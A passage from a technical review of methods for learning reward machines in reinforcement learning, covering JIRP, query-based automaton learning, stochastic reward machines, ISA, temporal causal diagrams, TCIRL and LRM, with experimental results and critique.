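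Two other changes saved time without losing the guarantee. The program inferred a new machine only once every 30 or 100 episodes. It also kept the learned values for any old state with an equivalent in the new machine, meaning a state that gives the same rewards on every future label sequence.

The most demanding test was a driving task. A car had to reach a destination, stop for exactly one time step at intersections when it was on an ordinary road, and never stop on a priority road. It earned a reward of 1 at the end if it had obeyed these rules throughout. The researchers wrote the labelling function by hand, with one rule each for stopping at an intersection, entering a priority road and reaching the destination. They assumed the car always correctly sensed which kind of road it was on.

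The experiments compared JIRP with hierarchical reinforcement learning, which trains separate controllers for subtasks, and with Q-learning given one extra bit per event to record whether the event had happened yet. The results come from ten runs per task.

| Scenario | Steps per episode | JIRP reached an optimal policy within | Both alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| driving | 100 | 100,000 steps | almost no reward after 2 million steps |
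| office, four tasks | 1,000 | 150,000 steps | 60% of the best possible reward after 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like grid, four tasks | 400 | 400,000 steps | 50% of the best possible reward after 600,000 steps |

The driving result probably shows the value of the right kind of memory, since a bit that records whether the car has ever stopped at an intersection can't show whether it has stopped at the current one. Xu and colleagues report on their conference poster that sample efficiency improved by a factor of at least 20. That agrees with the driving figures, but the office and Minecraft comparisons in the table are too short to show an improvement that large.

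In a typical driving run, the learned machine also looked different from the one the researchers had drawn, but the two gave the same rewards on every label trace possible on the road network.

### Asking for the rewards of chosen traces

JIRP has to wait until the agent happens to visit the office twice. A learner that could ask for the rewards of (office, office) would rule out machine B at once. This is the idea behind L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning finite automata from a teacher. The learner can ask about one chosen sequence (a membership query) or ask whether its current hypothesis is correct (an equivalence query). If the hypothesis is wrong, the teacher gives a counterexample.

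L* records the answers in a table. In a version for reward machines, each row stands for the events so far, each column for a possible next event, and each entry is the reward for that next event. For the Coffee task, the table begins like this:

| Events so far | Reward if coffee is next | Reward if office is next |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| coffee | 0 | 1 |
| office | 0 | 0 |
| coffee, coffee | 0 | 1 |

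Identical rows become one machine state. The rows for "none" and "office" match, so an early visit to the office leaves the machine in u₀. The rows for "coffee" and "coffee, coffee" match, so a second coffee leaves it in u₁. The result is machine A. The learner had to query (office, office) to fill in the table, so machine B was never a candidate.

An environment, though, has no teacher to ask. *Inferring Probabilistic Reward Machines from Non-Markovian Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Dohmen, Topper and colleagues, 2021) explains that equivalence queries are easier to replace than membership queries, because ordinary training already produces counterexamples. To answer a membership query, the agent must make the chosen sequence of events happen, which is itself a reinforcement-learning task.

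Xu, Wu and colleagues (2020) built such a system in *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples*. It first checks whether an earlier trace answers the query. If not, it builds a temporary reward machine that gives the agent a reward of 1 for each event in the chosen sequence, in order, and trains a separate policy on it. Even a policy that earns these rewards may not answer the query. For example, an agent trying to produce (office, office) still collects both rewards if it walks past the coffee machine between the two office visits, but its trace is then (office, coffee, office).

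If a query is still unanswered after 500 episodes, the system records the answer as negative and corrects it if the sequence occurs later. Until then, it can't distinguish a sequence that is impossible in this environment from one that is hard to produce. The number of membership queries grows with |Σ|n² + n log c, where |Σ| is the number of possible input symbols, n is the number of states in the final automaton and c is the length of the longest counterexample.

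The researchers compared this method with the SAT version of JIRP on five tasks. A dash means the method had not reached an optimal policy when training ended.

| Task | Training steps | Query learning | JIRP with SAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| office, four locations in order | 1 million | 0.2 million | – |
| office, three locations repeatedly | 2 million | 1.8 million | – |
| office, six locations in order | 6 million | 4.0 million | 4.5 million |
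| Minecraft, hammer | 400,000 | 190,000 | – |
| Minecraft, spear | 250,000 | 170,000 | – |

Xu, Wu and colleagues describe their method as at least 88.8% faster than the alternatives, but they seem to have mistaken the ratio of step counts for the saving. In the one task that both their method and JIRP solved, 4.0 million steps are about 89% of 4.5 million, which is a saving of 11%. The four tasks that JIRP did not solve in the time allowed are stronger evidence for their method.

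The step counts also suggest that queries usually took few steps. Hammer episodes lasted 400 steps, so 190,000 steps are only 475 episodes, fewer than a single query is allowed to use. Most answers must have come from stored traces or short attempts. Queries could take many more steps in an environment where the agent rarely produces the events it needs.

### Random rewards

JIRP and L* both require the same label trace to earn the same rewards every time. When rewards are random, either the data are contradictory or the machine is very large, as Neider described. Corazza, Gavran and Neider proposed a solution in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, first published in 2022. A stochastic reward machine moves between states like an ordinary reward machine, but each transition outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a fixed number.

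Their learner must know in advance a bound ε on how far rewards can stray from their average. The solver then treats each output as an unknown real number and replaces the exact constraint with

|o(p, ℓ) − r| ≤ ε

for every reward r that the agent received on reading ℓ in state p. When a counterexample appears, the learner first tries to adjust the outputs without changing the machine's structure. It calls the solver for a new structure only if that fails. Afterwards it sets each output to the midpoint between the lowest and highest rewards it has seen on that transition. Only the averages need to be right, because two machines with the same expected rewards lead to the same optimal policy.

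In the Mining example, an agent collects equipment, digs up one of two ores and sells it. One ore sells for 0.8 to 1.2 and the other for 0.9 to 1.3, so ε is 0.2. At first, a machine that ignores the type of ore may fit. Once the agent has received 0.85 for one ore and 1.28 for the other, no single value is within 0.2 of both, so the solver has to distinguish the two ores.

JIRP ran out of time on this task because it kept inferring larger machines. A simpler fix, which repeated every counterexample 20 times and averaged the rewards, worked but learned more slowly. In a farming task where the agent rarely saw the same trajectory twice, the averaging method stalled because it needed repeats, while the stochastic version learned an optimal policy. Without noise, all three methods performed equally well.

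The method fails when noise keeps it from distinguishing cases that should be rewarded differently. In an example from Dohmen and colleagues, an office coffee machine makes weak coffee 10% of the time, and delivering weak coffee earns 0. Rewards for delivering coffee then range from 0 to 1, so ε would have to be at least 0.5. A one-state reward machine that outputs 0.5 on the label "office" would then fit every visit, with or without coffee. Corazza and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption.

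Dohmen and colleagues instead make the machine's transitions random. After the agent picks up coffee, the machine moves to a "good coffee" state with probability 0.9 and to a "weak coffee" state with probability 0.1. They learn it with a version of L* that repeats each query many times and treats two rows as different only if their reward frequencies differ by more than

√(½ ln(2/C)) · (√(1/N) + √(1/N′)),

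where N and N′ are the numbers of samples and C sets the confidence level. With C = 0.05, about 10 samples on each side are enough to distinguish a success rate of 90% from one of 0%. Distinguishing 90% from 80% takes about 740 on each side, and the agent has to produce the right events every time.

### The objection that the reward already exists

All of these methods learn a reward rule from rewards that somebody or something must already have specified. Giving (coffee, office) the rewards (0, 1) and (office) the reward (0) requires knowing whether the agent fetched coffee first. In the experiments, the researchers wrote a program to supply the rewards. Anyone who can write such a program knows what the agent needs to remember and could give it the reward machine directly, as Toro Icarte and colleagues did in 2018. The convergence theorem does not solve this problem, since it guarantees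 only a machine that matches the supplied rewards, whether or not they are correct.

Xu and colleagues present JIRP as a way to learn faster, and the objection does not apply to that use. In the driving task, the rewards were correct, but the alternatives still failed because they lacked the right memory. The objection is largely right about JIRP as a way to specify tasks, but there are two replies.

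People can often judge success without being able to write a formula for it. Someone who receives a cup of coffee can report success without listing the states of a reward machine. The number of judgements might be manageable. If every episode runs to full length, JIRP's 150,000 steps in the office make up 150 episodes, and its 100,000 driving steps make up 1,000. For tasks that give a reward only at the end, a person could judge each episode once, and some methods learn from outcomes alone. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) reduces the demand further by using comparisons between two sequences instead of reward values.

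This reply works only if the judge makes no mistakes and can see what matters, which someone watching the care robot on video cannot. The machine must fit every label exactly, so no reward machine can fit the data if the judge marks (office) as a success once and a failure every other time.

The other reply is that a learned machine is more useful than the rewards it came from, because people can inspect and reuse it. An engineer who reads the table for machine B can see that an early visit to the office counts as much as fetching coffee, and can correct that entry before training continues. This is plausible for a machine with two states, but neither JIRP nor its stochastic version was published with a test of whether people find errors this way. The driving experiment gives reason for doubt, because the learned machine was right on every possible trace but did not resemble the rule its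 designers had in mind.

Reuse has clearer benefits, because once a person's judgements have produced a machine, it can supply rewards for further training without that person. The machine refers only to events, so it also works in a rearranged office if somebody adapts the labelling function. However, it may give the wrong rewards for traces that only the new layout permits, as with the second door to the office. In 2020, Xu and colleagues still listed transfer between different tasks as future work.

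## Learning from traces marked only as success, failure or unfinished

JIRP needs someone to supply a correct reward after every step, whereas Induction of Subgoal Automata (ISA) needs only the success signal. *Induction of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method, and a longer version of the paper added a faster search and many more experiments. The designer still provides the vocabulary and an accurate labelling function, but doesn't have to decide how much reward to give for fetching the coffee.

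ISA runs the same kind of counterexample loop as JIRP. After each step it compares the success signal with the state of its current machine. If the two do not match, for example because the attempt is unfinished but the machine is already in u_A, ISA stores the trace, ends the attempt and learns a new machine.

### From traces to logical rules

ISA finds a machine using inductive logic programming. A system of this kind takes background knowledge, examples and a list of candidate rules, and searches for the smallest set of rules that, combined with the background knowledge, accounts for every example. ISA uses an existing system, ILASP, whose rules state that one fact holds if certain other facts do or don't. *DeepSynth* (Hasanbeig, Yogananda Jeppu and colleagues, 2019) instead uses program synthesis to build automata that divide a task into stages.

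The successful Coffee trace, ({}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}), becomes a list of facts: obs(coffee, 1), obs(office, 4), one fact for each step from 0 to 4, and last(4), which marks the end. Each example also includes a requirement that depends on its label. The finished program must derive "accept" and not "reject" from a successful trace, "reject" and not "accept" from a failed one, and neither from an unfinished one.

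The background knowledge describes how any machine reads a trace, so ILASP has to learn only the transitions. In slightly simplified notation, these three rules describe the move from u₀ to u₁ on a label with coffee and without office:

| Rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ed(u₀, u₁) | A transition leads from u₀ to u₁. |
| blocked(u₀, u₁, T) :- not obs(coffee, T) | It is closed at step T if coffee does not occur. |
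| blocked(u₀, u₁, T) :- obs(office, T) | It is closed at step T if office occurs. |

The rules define when a transition is closed because ILASP needs a limit on rule length. A rule for when it is open would have to include all its conditions, and the designer would have to guess how many there could be. A blocking rule needs only one condition. Parallel transitions from one state to another express "or", and the designer sets their maximum number, κ, instead of guessing the number of conditions.

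For a machine with n states, including u_A and u_R, and a vocabulary of |P| events, the number of candidate rules is

(n − 2)(n − 1) · κ · (1 + 2|P|).

The Coffee task has four states and eight events, so with κ = 1 there are 102 candidates.

### Minimality, symmetry and convergence

ISA starts with only u₀, u_A and u_R. If ILASP proves that no selection of rules fits the stored traces, ISA adds a state and searches again. The first machine it finds therefore has the fewest states possible for the chosen κ. A larger κ can reduce the number of states needed. For example, "fetch coffee or mail, then go to the office" takes five states with κ = 1 and four with κ = 2.

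Much of the search would be wasted on machines that differ only in how their states are numbered. In a task where the agent must visit A, B, C and D in order, the three intermediate states can be numbered in 3! = 6 ways. The 2019 version of ISA required each trace to pass through states in increasing numerical order. That rule cannot fix the numbering of two states on separate routes, such as "has coffee" and "has mail" in the task of delivering both.

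The later version numbers states in the order a breadth-first search from u₀ reaches them, breaking ties with a fixed ordering of transition conditions. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that each machine then has exactly one valid numbering, so the rule removes renumbered copies without removing any machine entirely. It cut the average search time from 277 to 19 seconds for the coffee and mail task, and from 1,070 to 163 seconds for the A to D task.

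ISA provably revises its machine only finitely many times if the correct machine is among the candidates because, as with JIRP, the number of candidates is finite and a refuted machine can't return. In practice, ILASP must also finish each search. The resulting bound is too large to be useful, since 102 candidate rules allow 2¹⁰² (about 5 × 10³⁰) selections.

The paper's proof shows only that the revisions stop, though the paper describes this result as convergence to the correct machine or an equivalent one. The revisions will stop at a wrong machine if the agent never produces a trace that contradicts it, so the theorem for JIRP also requires continued exploration and long episodes.

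### How the learned machines performed

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues tested ISA in the office, in a 39 by 39 crafting grid where the agent visits materials and workstations in a required order, and in a box of moving coloured balls. They ran each task 20 times, with a limit of two hours per search. The averages below exclude runs that exceeded the limit. Search time is the total for all the machines learned in a run.

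| Task | States | Stored traces | Successes among them | Search time | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| office, coffee | 4 | 8.7 | 2.4 | 0.4 seconds | 0 |
| office, coffee and mail | 6 | 29.0 | 3.9 | 19 seconds | 0 |
| office, A to D in order | 6 | 54.9 | 1.6 | 163 seconds | 0 |
| crafting, gold | 6 | 30.6 | 2.2 | 61 seconds | 0 |
| crafting, axe | 7 | 46.6 | 3.3 | 50 minutes | 4 |
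| crafting, gem | 8 | 116.8 | 1.2 | 103 minutes | 9 |

In most tasks, agents with learned machines eventually earned about as much reward as agents given a handcrafted machine from the start, though some took longer to do so. The gap was larger in the hardest crafting tasks, mainly because the researchers scored runs that exceeded the time limit as zero.

Part of the delay comes from relearning, because the version of Q-learning that JIRP also uses starts again from scratch when the machine changes. ISA can instead train a separate policy for each transition condition, such as "reach the office", and reuse it in any later machine with the same condition. In the Coffee task, agents trained this way recovered quickly from a change of machine.

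The machine can also supply the shaping rewards that designers otherwise write by hand. ISA gives each state u a potential Φ(u), equal to the number of states minus the number of transitions from u to u_A, and adds γΦ(u′) − Φ(u) to the reward for moving from u to u′. Shaping of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. If transitions are counted along the longest route without loops, u₀ has potential 2 and u₁ has 3, so with γ = 0.99 the agent receives an extra 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97 for picking up coffee. If they are counted along the shortest route, u₀ also has potential 3, because a square with both coffee and the office would lead straight to u_A. The agent then receives a shaping reward of −0.03 for picking up coffee, even in a layout with no such square. In the Coffee task, agents learned faster with the longest route.

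ISA needed few successes, roughly one for each route through the machine to u_A. A human judge would have to label more than the stored traces counted in the table, because ISA has to check every attempt to find them. In the office, the environment supplied the success signal for all 10,000 attempts in each run. A person could stop judging once the machine seemed right, but wouldn't know whether another counterexample was still to come.

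The agent must also reach its first success by chance, because ISA learns no machine before then. When attempts at the A to D task were limited to 100 steps, the agent succeeded at least once in only 9 of 20 runs, even with 100 different layouts to practise on.

The search times also depend on two shortcuts, which require the designer to know in advance that step counts do not matter and that no stage of the task can repeat. ISA deleted empty labels and immediate repeats from every trace. Without this step, the search for coffee and mail took 2.6 hours instead of 19 seconds, and the A to D task exceeded the limit in every run. The researchers also ruled out machines with loops. Allowing loops raised the time for coffee and mail to 13 minutes, but some tasks need them. In one variant, stepping on a decoration makes the agent drop its coffee and go back for more, and the loop-free search found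 a machine in only half the runs.

### How many events a designer can offer

The office vocabulary has eight events, but no task needs them all. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues repeated the experiments with only the relevant events.

| Task | Irrelevant events | Stored traces, all events | Stored traces, relevant only | Search time, all events | Search time, relevant only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
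| coffee | 5 | 8.7 | 6.4 | 0.4 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| coffee and mail | 4 | 29.0 | 16.1 | 18.9 seconds | 1.5 seconds |
| A to D in order | 3 | 54.9 | 30.9 | 163.2 seconds | 9.2 seconds |

The 2019 experiments gave almost the same result for coffee and mail, with 46% fewer traces and 92% less search time. ISA needs the additional traces to rule out coincidences. If the agent happened to cross square B on its way to the first success, only another trace can show that B isn't part of the task.

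An irrelevant event adds more candidate rules when the machine has more states. With κ = 1, it adds 12 rules for four states, 40 for six and 84 for eight. Search time grows faster than the number of rules. In the coffee-and-mail task, four irrelevant events increased the candidates from 180 to 340 but multiplied the time by almost 13. If every further four events multiplied the time by the same factor, the search would take about 50 minutes with 16 events and more than ten hours with 20. This is a guess from two data points, and none of the ISA experiments used more than eight events.

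So for a short task, a designer can include events that are only possibly relevant, because an unnecessary event adds some computation but more data can't make up for a missing one. For a task with six or more states, even a few unnecessary events add a lot of computation, and it may be better to divide the task. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest using small machines that call each other, but leave this for future work.

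A large vocabulary of events increases computation and can also lead the learner to a machine that misses the task. Suppose the designer adds an event for a light that comes on when the coffee has been delivered. Every successful trace then ends with the light, and no other trace contains it. The smallest machine that fits the traces has a single rule, "light means success", and ignores the coffee and the office. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues give essentially this example, with an event that indicates the goal has been achieved. If the agent later found the switch for the light, the machine would reward it for pressing the switch without delivering coffee.

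### Why the smallest machine drops the coffee

The same thing happens without a light in a building where the agent can reach the office only through the coffee room. The short machine, which rewards any visit to the office, and the long machine, which requires coffee first, both fit every attempt there. They differ only on traces such as ({office}), which cannot occur in that building.

ISA tries machines with fewer states first, so it stops at the short machine. Adding a state to record the coffee would make the machine larger without fitting the traces any better. The missing state matters once a second door lets the agent reach the office without the coffee.

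More attempts do not help, because the trace that would rule out the short machine has probability zero. Failed attempts do not help either, because they are not negative examples. In inductive logic programming, a negative example is one that the learned program must not accept. A failed attempt is a positive example, because the agent produced it and the machine must account for it by ending in u_R. ISA uses no negative examples.

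Preferring larger machines would not solve the problem, since many of them fit the same data with arbitrary requirements. One might require any two events before the office, for instance. Preferring machines that predict well is more promising. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues note that a method does not overgeneralise in this way if it chooses the machine that best predicts the next event. A machine that tracks whether the coffee has come first makes better predictions, because the office can come next only after the coffee.

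In their experiments, they reduced the problem by training on many random layouts, some of which let the agent reach the office first. How well this works depends on the layouts. In one set of ten, coffee and the office never shared a square, so ISA could learn the direct transition from u₀ to u_A only from the larger sets. Random layouts are easy to generate in a simulator, but someone with one real building would have to alter it to get other layouts.

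### Adding traces that cannot happen

Another remedy is to give the learner negative examples, which are traces the environment can't produce and the machine must not accept. With ({office}) as a negative example, the short machine no longer fits, and ISA has to add a state for the coffee. ILASP already supports negative examples.

It is hard to know which traces are impossible. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues suggest learning a model of the environment's transition probabilities and exploring more thoroughly. Treating every short sequence that has not yet occurred as impossible would be simpler, but it could wrongly exclude rare sequences. An event with a 1% chance per attempt has about a 5% chance of not occurring in 300 attempts. In the set of ten layouts, this rule would have classed the label {coffee, office} as impossible and prevented the machine from counting it as a success. The first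 layout with coffee and the office on the same square would then have contradicted the negative example.

Even a perfect list of impossible traces would not show what the person wants. Suppose the task is only to reach the office, and the coffee room is on the way. The attempts, their outcomes and the list would be the same as in the Coffee task. The negative example ({office}) would force the machine to require coffee, so after the second door opened, the agent would get no reward for walking straight into the office. Negative examples therefore replace one guess with another, which is usually safer because it does not reward unfamiliar behaviour.

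### Modelling the order of events

A designer may already know that the coffee always comes before the office. Paliwal, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Temporal-Logic-Based Causal Diagrams*, proposed a way to write such knowledge down, because machines that describe a task often leave out how the environment works. Each node of their diagram is a statement in temporal logic, and an arrow from φ to ψ means that φ causes ψ. As *Decentralizing Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Causal Information* (2025) explains, each arrow becomes the formula

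G(φ → ψ),

which means that at every step where φ holds, ψ must hold too. For the building with one entrance, φ could be "the attempt begins" and ψ "the office does not occur before the coffee". An algorithm combines the formulas for all the arrows and translates them into a finite automaton that accepts only the event sequences the environment permits.

This automaton keeps facts about the building separate from the reward machine. *Expediting Reinforcement Learning by Incorporating Knowledge About Temporal Causality in the Environment* (Corazza, Partovi Aria et al., 2025) adds such diagrams to reward machines with random transitions. The aim is to speed up policy learning and make it easier to move a task to an environment with a different causal structure, such as one where a second door has been opened. However, the method starts from an existing reward machine, so if that machine already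 omits the coffee step, removing the arrow from the diagram does not restore it.

In September 2026, Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues showed in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* that an agent can learn one kind of causal pattern for itself. Their method, TCIRL, applies to environments that change permanently once a hidden sequence of events has occurred. In a simulated gene therapy on a 5 by 5 grid, a patient's symptoms get worse with probability 0.75 per step until the agent has visited gene sites 1, 2, 1 and 4 in that order. After that, they improve with the same probability. The agent sees the symptoms but not which phase the patient is in.

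TCIRL learns an automaton that tracks the phase, using counterexamples and a SAT solver much as JIRP does. It learns from markers, which are events that can occur in only one phase. A rise in symptoms, for example, means that the change has not happened yet. TCIRL recovered the correct automaton and performed as well as an agent that knew the pattern from the start, while ordinary Q-learning failed to trigger the change in 58% of its test episodes. The convergence proof assumes that the markers are reliable and that, for every wrong automaton, some reachable episode contains markers that contradict it.

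TCIRL removes the need to write this kind of causal pattern by hand, though a designer must still specify the markers. It does not restore the missing coffee, because its automaton describes how the environment responds to actions and its reward depends only on the current transition. In the office, the reward depends on the order of events. The constraint that coffee comes first also holds from the beginning, so there is no change of phase to detect.

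TCIRL also looks for the smallest automaton that fits, which probably exposes it to the same error. If the agent could reach site 2 only through site 1, an automaton for the shorter sequence 2, 1, 4 would make the same predictions in every possible episode, but it would be wrong as soon as another path to site 2 opened.

Causal knowledge could still help a program choose what to ask a person. The program could compare the short and long machines, find that ({office}) is the shortest trace they classify differently, and check it against the automaton for the building. That trace cannot occur in the building, so further exploration would be useless, but the program could ask a person whether arriving without coffee should count as success. One answer would settle the choice between these two machines. A larger vocabulary would leave more candidate machines to compare, and the person would have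 to judge situations that nobody has ever seen in that building.

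## Learning a memory when the agent sees only part of the world

In the Coffee task, the agent always sees which square it is on and only has to remember whether it has the coffee. In many environments, an agent must also remember facts about its surroundings that it can no longer see. *Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2019) proposed LRM, a method that learns a reward machine to serve as the agent's memory in such environments. A longer version, *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021), became a journal article in 2023. As with JIRP, the designer supplies the vocabulary and the labelling function, and the environment supplies the rewards.

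### The cookie task

One of the paper's test environments has an orange, a green and a blue room, all connected by a hallway. The agent sees only the area it is in. When it presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the green or the blue room. Eating the cookie earns a reward of 1, and the agent can then press the button again. If it presses the button before eating the cookie, that cookie disappears and a new one appears at random.

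The standard model for such tasks is the partially observable Markov decision process. The environment still has a state s, but the agent receives only an observation o, drawn with probability ω(o|s). In the hallway, the agent sees the same thing whether the cookie is in the green room, in the blue room or nowhere. It should go to a different room in each case, so it can't choose well from the current observation alone.

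The vocabulary has seven events: one for each of the four areas, "cookie" (there is a cookie in the agent's room), "eaten" and "button". A machine with a single state that outputs 1 on "eaten" and 0 otherwise predicts every reward correctly. A learner such as JIRP, which looks for the smallest machine that fits the rewards, would therefore choose it, and the agent would have no memory. Fitting rewards worked in the Coffee task because the reward for reaching the office depended on an earlier event. In the cookie task, the agent needs memory to find the cookie, but the reward for eating it doesn't depend on earlier events.

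Sometimes the smallest machine that fits the rewards records only part of what the agent needs to remember. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) gives an example in which an agent must fetch a key, enter a locked room with a toilet, and then sit on a sofa elsewhere. The smallest machine for this task has two states, which record whether the agent has reached the toilet but not whether it has the key.

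### Perfect reward machines

Toro Icarte and colleagues call a reward machine perfect if its state and the current observation predict what happens next as well as the entire history does. For every trajectory that any policy can produce,

Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ) = Pr(oₜ₊₁, rₜ | oₜ, xₜ, aₜ),

where xₜ is the machine's state at time t. An optimal policy over pairs of observation and machine state is then optimal for the original task, even compared with policies that use the full history.

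The cookie task has a perfect machine with four states:

- u₀: there is no cookie.
- u₁: there is a cookie in the green or the blue room.
- u₂: the cookie is in the green room.
- u₃: the cookie is in the blue room.

Pressing the button always leads to u₁. From there, the machine moves to u₂ if the agent sees the cookie in the green room or finds the blue room empty, and to u₃ if the agent sees the cookie in the blue room or finds the green room empty. Eating the cookie returns the machine to u₀.

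An agent can act optimally with a machine of only three states if it always checks the blue room first and then the green one. The researchers nevertheless chose prediction as the criterion, because searching for the machine whose best policy earns the most reward would require solving a reinforcement-learning problem for every candidate.

### The learning objective

Testing the definition directly would also be expensive, because each candidate would need its own model of the next observation, which might be an image. LRM predicts only labels, and only which ones can come next, not how likely each one is. It scores a candidate machine in three steps:

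1. Run the machine along every label trace and note its state at each step.
2. For each machine state u and label ℓ, collect the set N(u, ℓ) of all labels that came immediately after ℓ while the machine was in u.
3. For each step of each trace, take the logarithm of the size of the matching set, and add these up.

LRM looks for the machine that minimises this total,

Σᵢ Σₜ log |N(xᵢₜ, ℓᵢₜ)|,

where i numbers the traces and t the steps, among machines with at most u_max states. If all labels in a set are equally likely, the one that actually came next had probability 1/|N|, so minimising the total is the same as maximising the likelihood of the data. A set with one label adds nothing, since log 1 = 0.

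Here are two short traces from the cookie task, without immediate repeats:

- hallway, orange, orange + button, hallway, blue, hallway, green + cookie
- hallway, orange, orange + button, hallway, green, hallway, blue + cookie

Only the hallway is ever followed by more than one label, so every other step adds zero to the total. The table compares the one-state machine with the perfect one, using natural logarithms.

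| Machine | State in the hallway | Labels seen next | Steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one state | the only state | orange; blue; green; blue + cookie; green + cookie | 6 | 6 × log 5 = 9.66 |
| perfect | u₀ | orange | 2 | 0 |
| perfect | u₁ | blue; green | 2 | 2 × log 2 = 1.39 |
| perfect | u₂ | green + cookie | 1 | 0 |
| perfect | u₃ | blue + cookie | 1 | 0 |

The perfect machine has the lower score, 1.39 against 9.66. The three-state machine scores 3 × log 3 = 3.30, because it doesn't record that the agent has found the green room empty.

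The gap per step shrinks with more data but does not disappear. An agent that wanders at random will eventually go from the hallway into every room in every state. In u₂, the next label can be orange, blue, or green + cookie, because the green room is never empty and the blue room never has a cookie. States u₀ and u₃ also allow three labels, while u₁ and the one-state machine allow all five. Remembering a fact lowers the objective in the long run only if it rules out some of the next labels, so counting visits to the hallway, for example, would not help.

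With little data, though, extra states can lower the cost by memorising coincidences. The longer paper gives average costs for machines with at most five and at most ten states. These are the lowest averages that any of its search methods reached on the cookie task:

| Steps of experience | At most 5 states | At most 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12.6 | 6.5 |
| 10,000 | 226.7 | 204.5 |
| 100,000 | 2,699.7 | 2,658.9 |
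| 1,000,000 | 26,462.6 | 26,461.7 |

Four states are enough for a perfect machine, so most of the gain from ten states at 1,000 steps is probably memorisation. The gain almost disappears at a million steps.

The objective does not use rewards. Once LRM has chosen a machine, it sets the reward for each state-label pair to the average reward observed for that pair.

### Searching for the machine

About nine different labels can occur in the cookie task. A machine with ten states has 90 state-label pairs, each of which can lead to any of the ten states, so there are 10⁹⁰ possible machines. The 2019 version used tabu search, which starts from a random machine, scores every machine that differs from it in one transition, and moves to the best one. The search keeps a list of recently visited machines to avoid going back to them.

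One reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) was mainly concerned about whether this search would scale. In the longer paper, Toro Icarte and colleagues compared four methods on 120 problems with a limit of ten minutes each. Two were exact solvers, which can prove that a solution is optimal if they have enough time. The other new method, local search with restarts, also moves to the best neighbouring machine, but starts again from a random one when no neighbour is better.

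| Method | Average cost | Problems on which it found the best machine |
|---|---|---|
| mixed integer linear programming (exact) | 9,733 | 38 |
| constraint programming (exact) | 7,900 | 60 |
| local search with restarts | 7,252 | 85 |
| tabu search | 7,325 | 28 |

Integer programming found the best machine on all 30 problems with 1,000 steps of experience, but on none with a million. Local search with restarts found the best machine on all 30 of the largest problems. These counts credit every method that tied for best. Local search took less than 2.5 minutes for a million steps, though it used 62 parallel processes. Larger vocabularies are still difficult because the number of neighbouring machines grows with the number of labels.

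Part of the speed comes from deleting immediate repeats, as ISA does. This shortens a million steps in the cookie task to about 49,000. Deleting repeats is safe only if the agent learns nothing new by staying in the same situation longer.

### When LRM learns a new machine

LRM first collects 200,000 steps of random behaviour and learns a machine from them. The agent then trains with that machine. If the agent sees a label not in the current set N(u, ℓ), LRM adds the trace to its data and searches for a new machine. LRM adopts the new machine only if it has a lower objective value than the current one, and the agent then relearns its policy from scratch.

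JIRP revises its machine after an unexpected reward, but LRM does so only after an unexpected label, so LRM can keep a machine that allows too many labels. Once the one-state machine has all five labels in its hallway set, nothing the agent sees on leaving the hallway will trigger a new search. LRM will then end up with a good machine only if the first search finds one or an unexpected label elsewhere triggers another search.

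### Results against recurrent networks

The usual way to give an agent memory is a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared LRM with three policy-gradient methods, A3C, ACER and PPO, which adjust a policy directly towards higher reward. All three used an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. A fourth baseline, DDQN, received the last ten observations instead.

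Two other tasks used the same rooms as the cookie task. In the symbol task, a sign in the orange room shows which symbol the agent must visit and sometimes in which room. In the 2-keys task, the agent must open two doors to reach the coffee, but it can carry only one key at a time and has to remember where the other one is. A hand-drawn perfect machine for the 2-keys task has seven states.

With local search, LRM reached an optimal policy in the cookie task and a nearly optimal one in the symbol task. The baselines did better than random behaviour but made little progress on any of the three tasks. *Searching for Markovian Subproblems to Address Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues), an earlier short version, reports the same for the baselines even after 5 million training steps. The comparison favoured the baselines, because they also received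 the labels and the researchers reported the best of at least 30 runs for each recurrent method but the median of 30 runs for LRM.

LRM came in two versions. One trained a single network on the observation and the machine state, while the other trained a separate network for each machine state and shared experience between them, as JIRP's version of Q-learning does. When part of the world is hidden, some experiences should not be shared. For example, finding a cookie in the green room should not influence the policy for u₃, where this can't happen. LRM therefore shares an experience with another machine state only if the label is in that state's set. The version with sharing learned faster, and it ended with a much better policy in the 2-keys task.

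The recurrent networks seem to have failed because they had difficulty learning what to store, and probably not because they lacked capacity. *On The Expressivity of Recurrent Neural Cascades* (2023) shows that three one-bit memories and the current input are enough to predict how the cookie task develops, and the LSTMs had between 64 and 512 units.

An agent can also overcome that difficulty without a reward machine. *The act of remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gave PPO a buffer for six past observations and let the agent decide at each step whether to store the current one. On tasks with the same hallway layout, PPO with this buffer succeeded, while PPO with an LSTM did no better than random behaviour. LRM's results are therefore good evidence against these LSTM agents, but they don't show that an agent needs a reward machine. The machine's clearer advantage is that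 a person can read what its states mean, such as "the cookie is in the green room".

### What the labels must reveal

LRM can learn to track a hidden fact only if the labels include the events that change it. If the designer leaves "button" out of the vocabulary, for example, a visit to the orange room produces the same labels whether or not the agent presses the button. No machine can then reliably track whether there is a cookie, and no perfect machine exists.

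LRM gives no warning when this happens. JIRP's solver, by contrast, finds no machine if identical label traces earn different rewards. LRM's objective always has a minimum, so LRM returns the best machine available. That machine may still be useful, and in this case it could record where the agent last saw a cookie.

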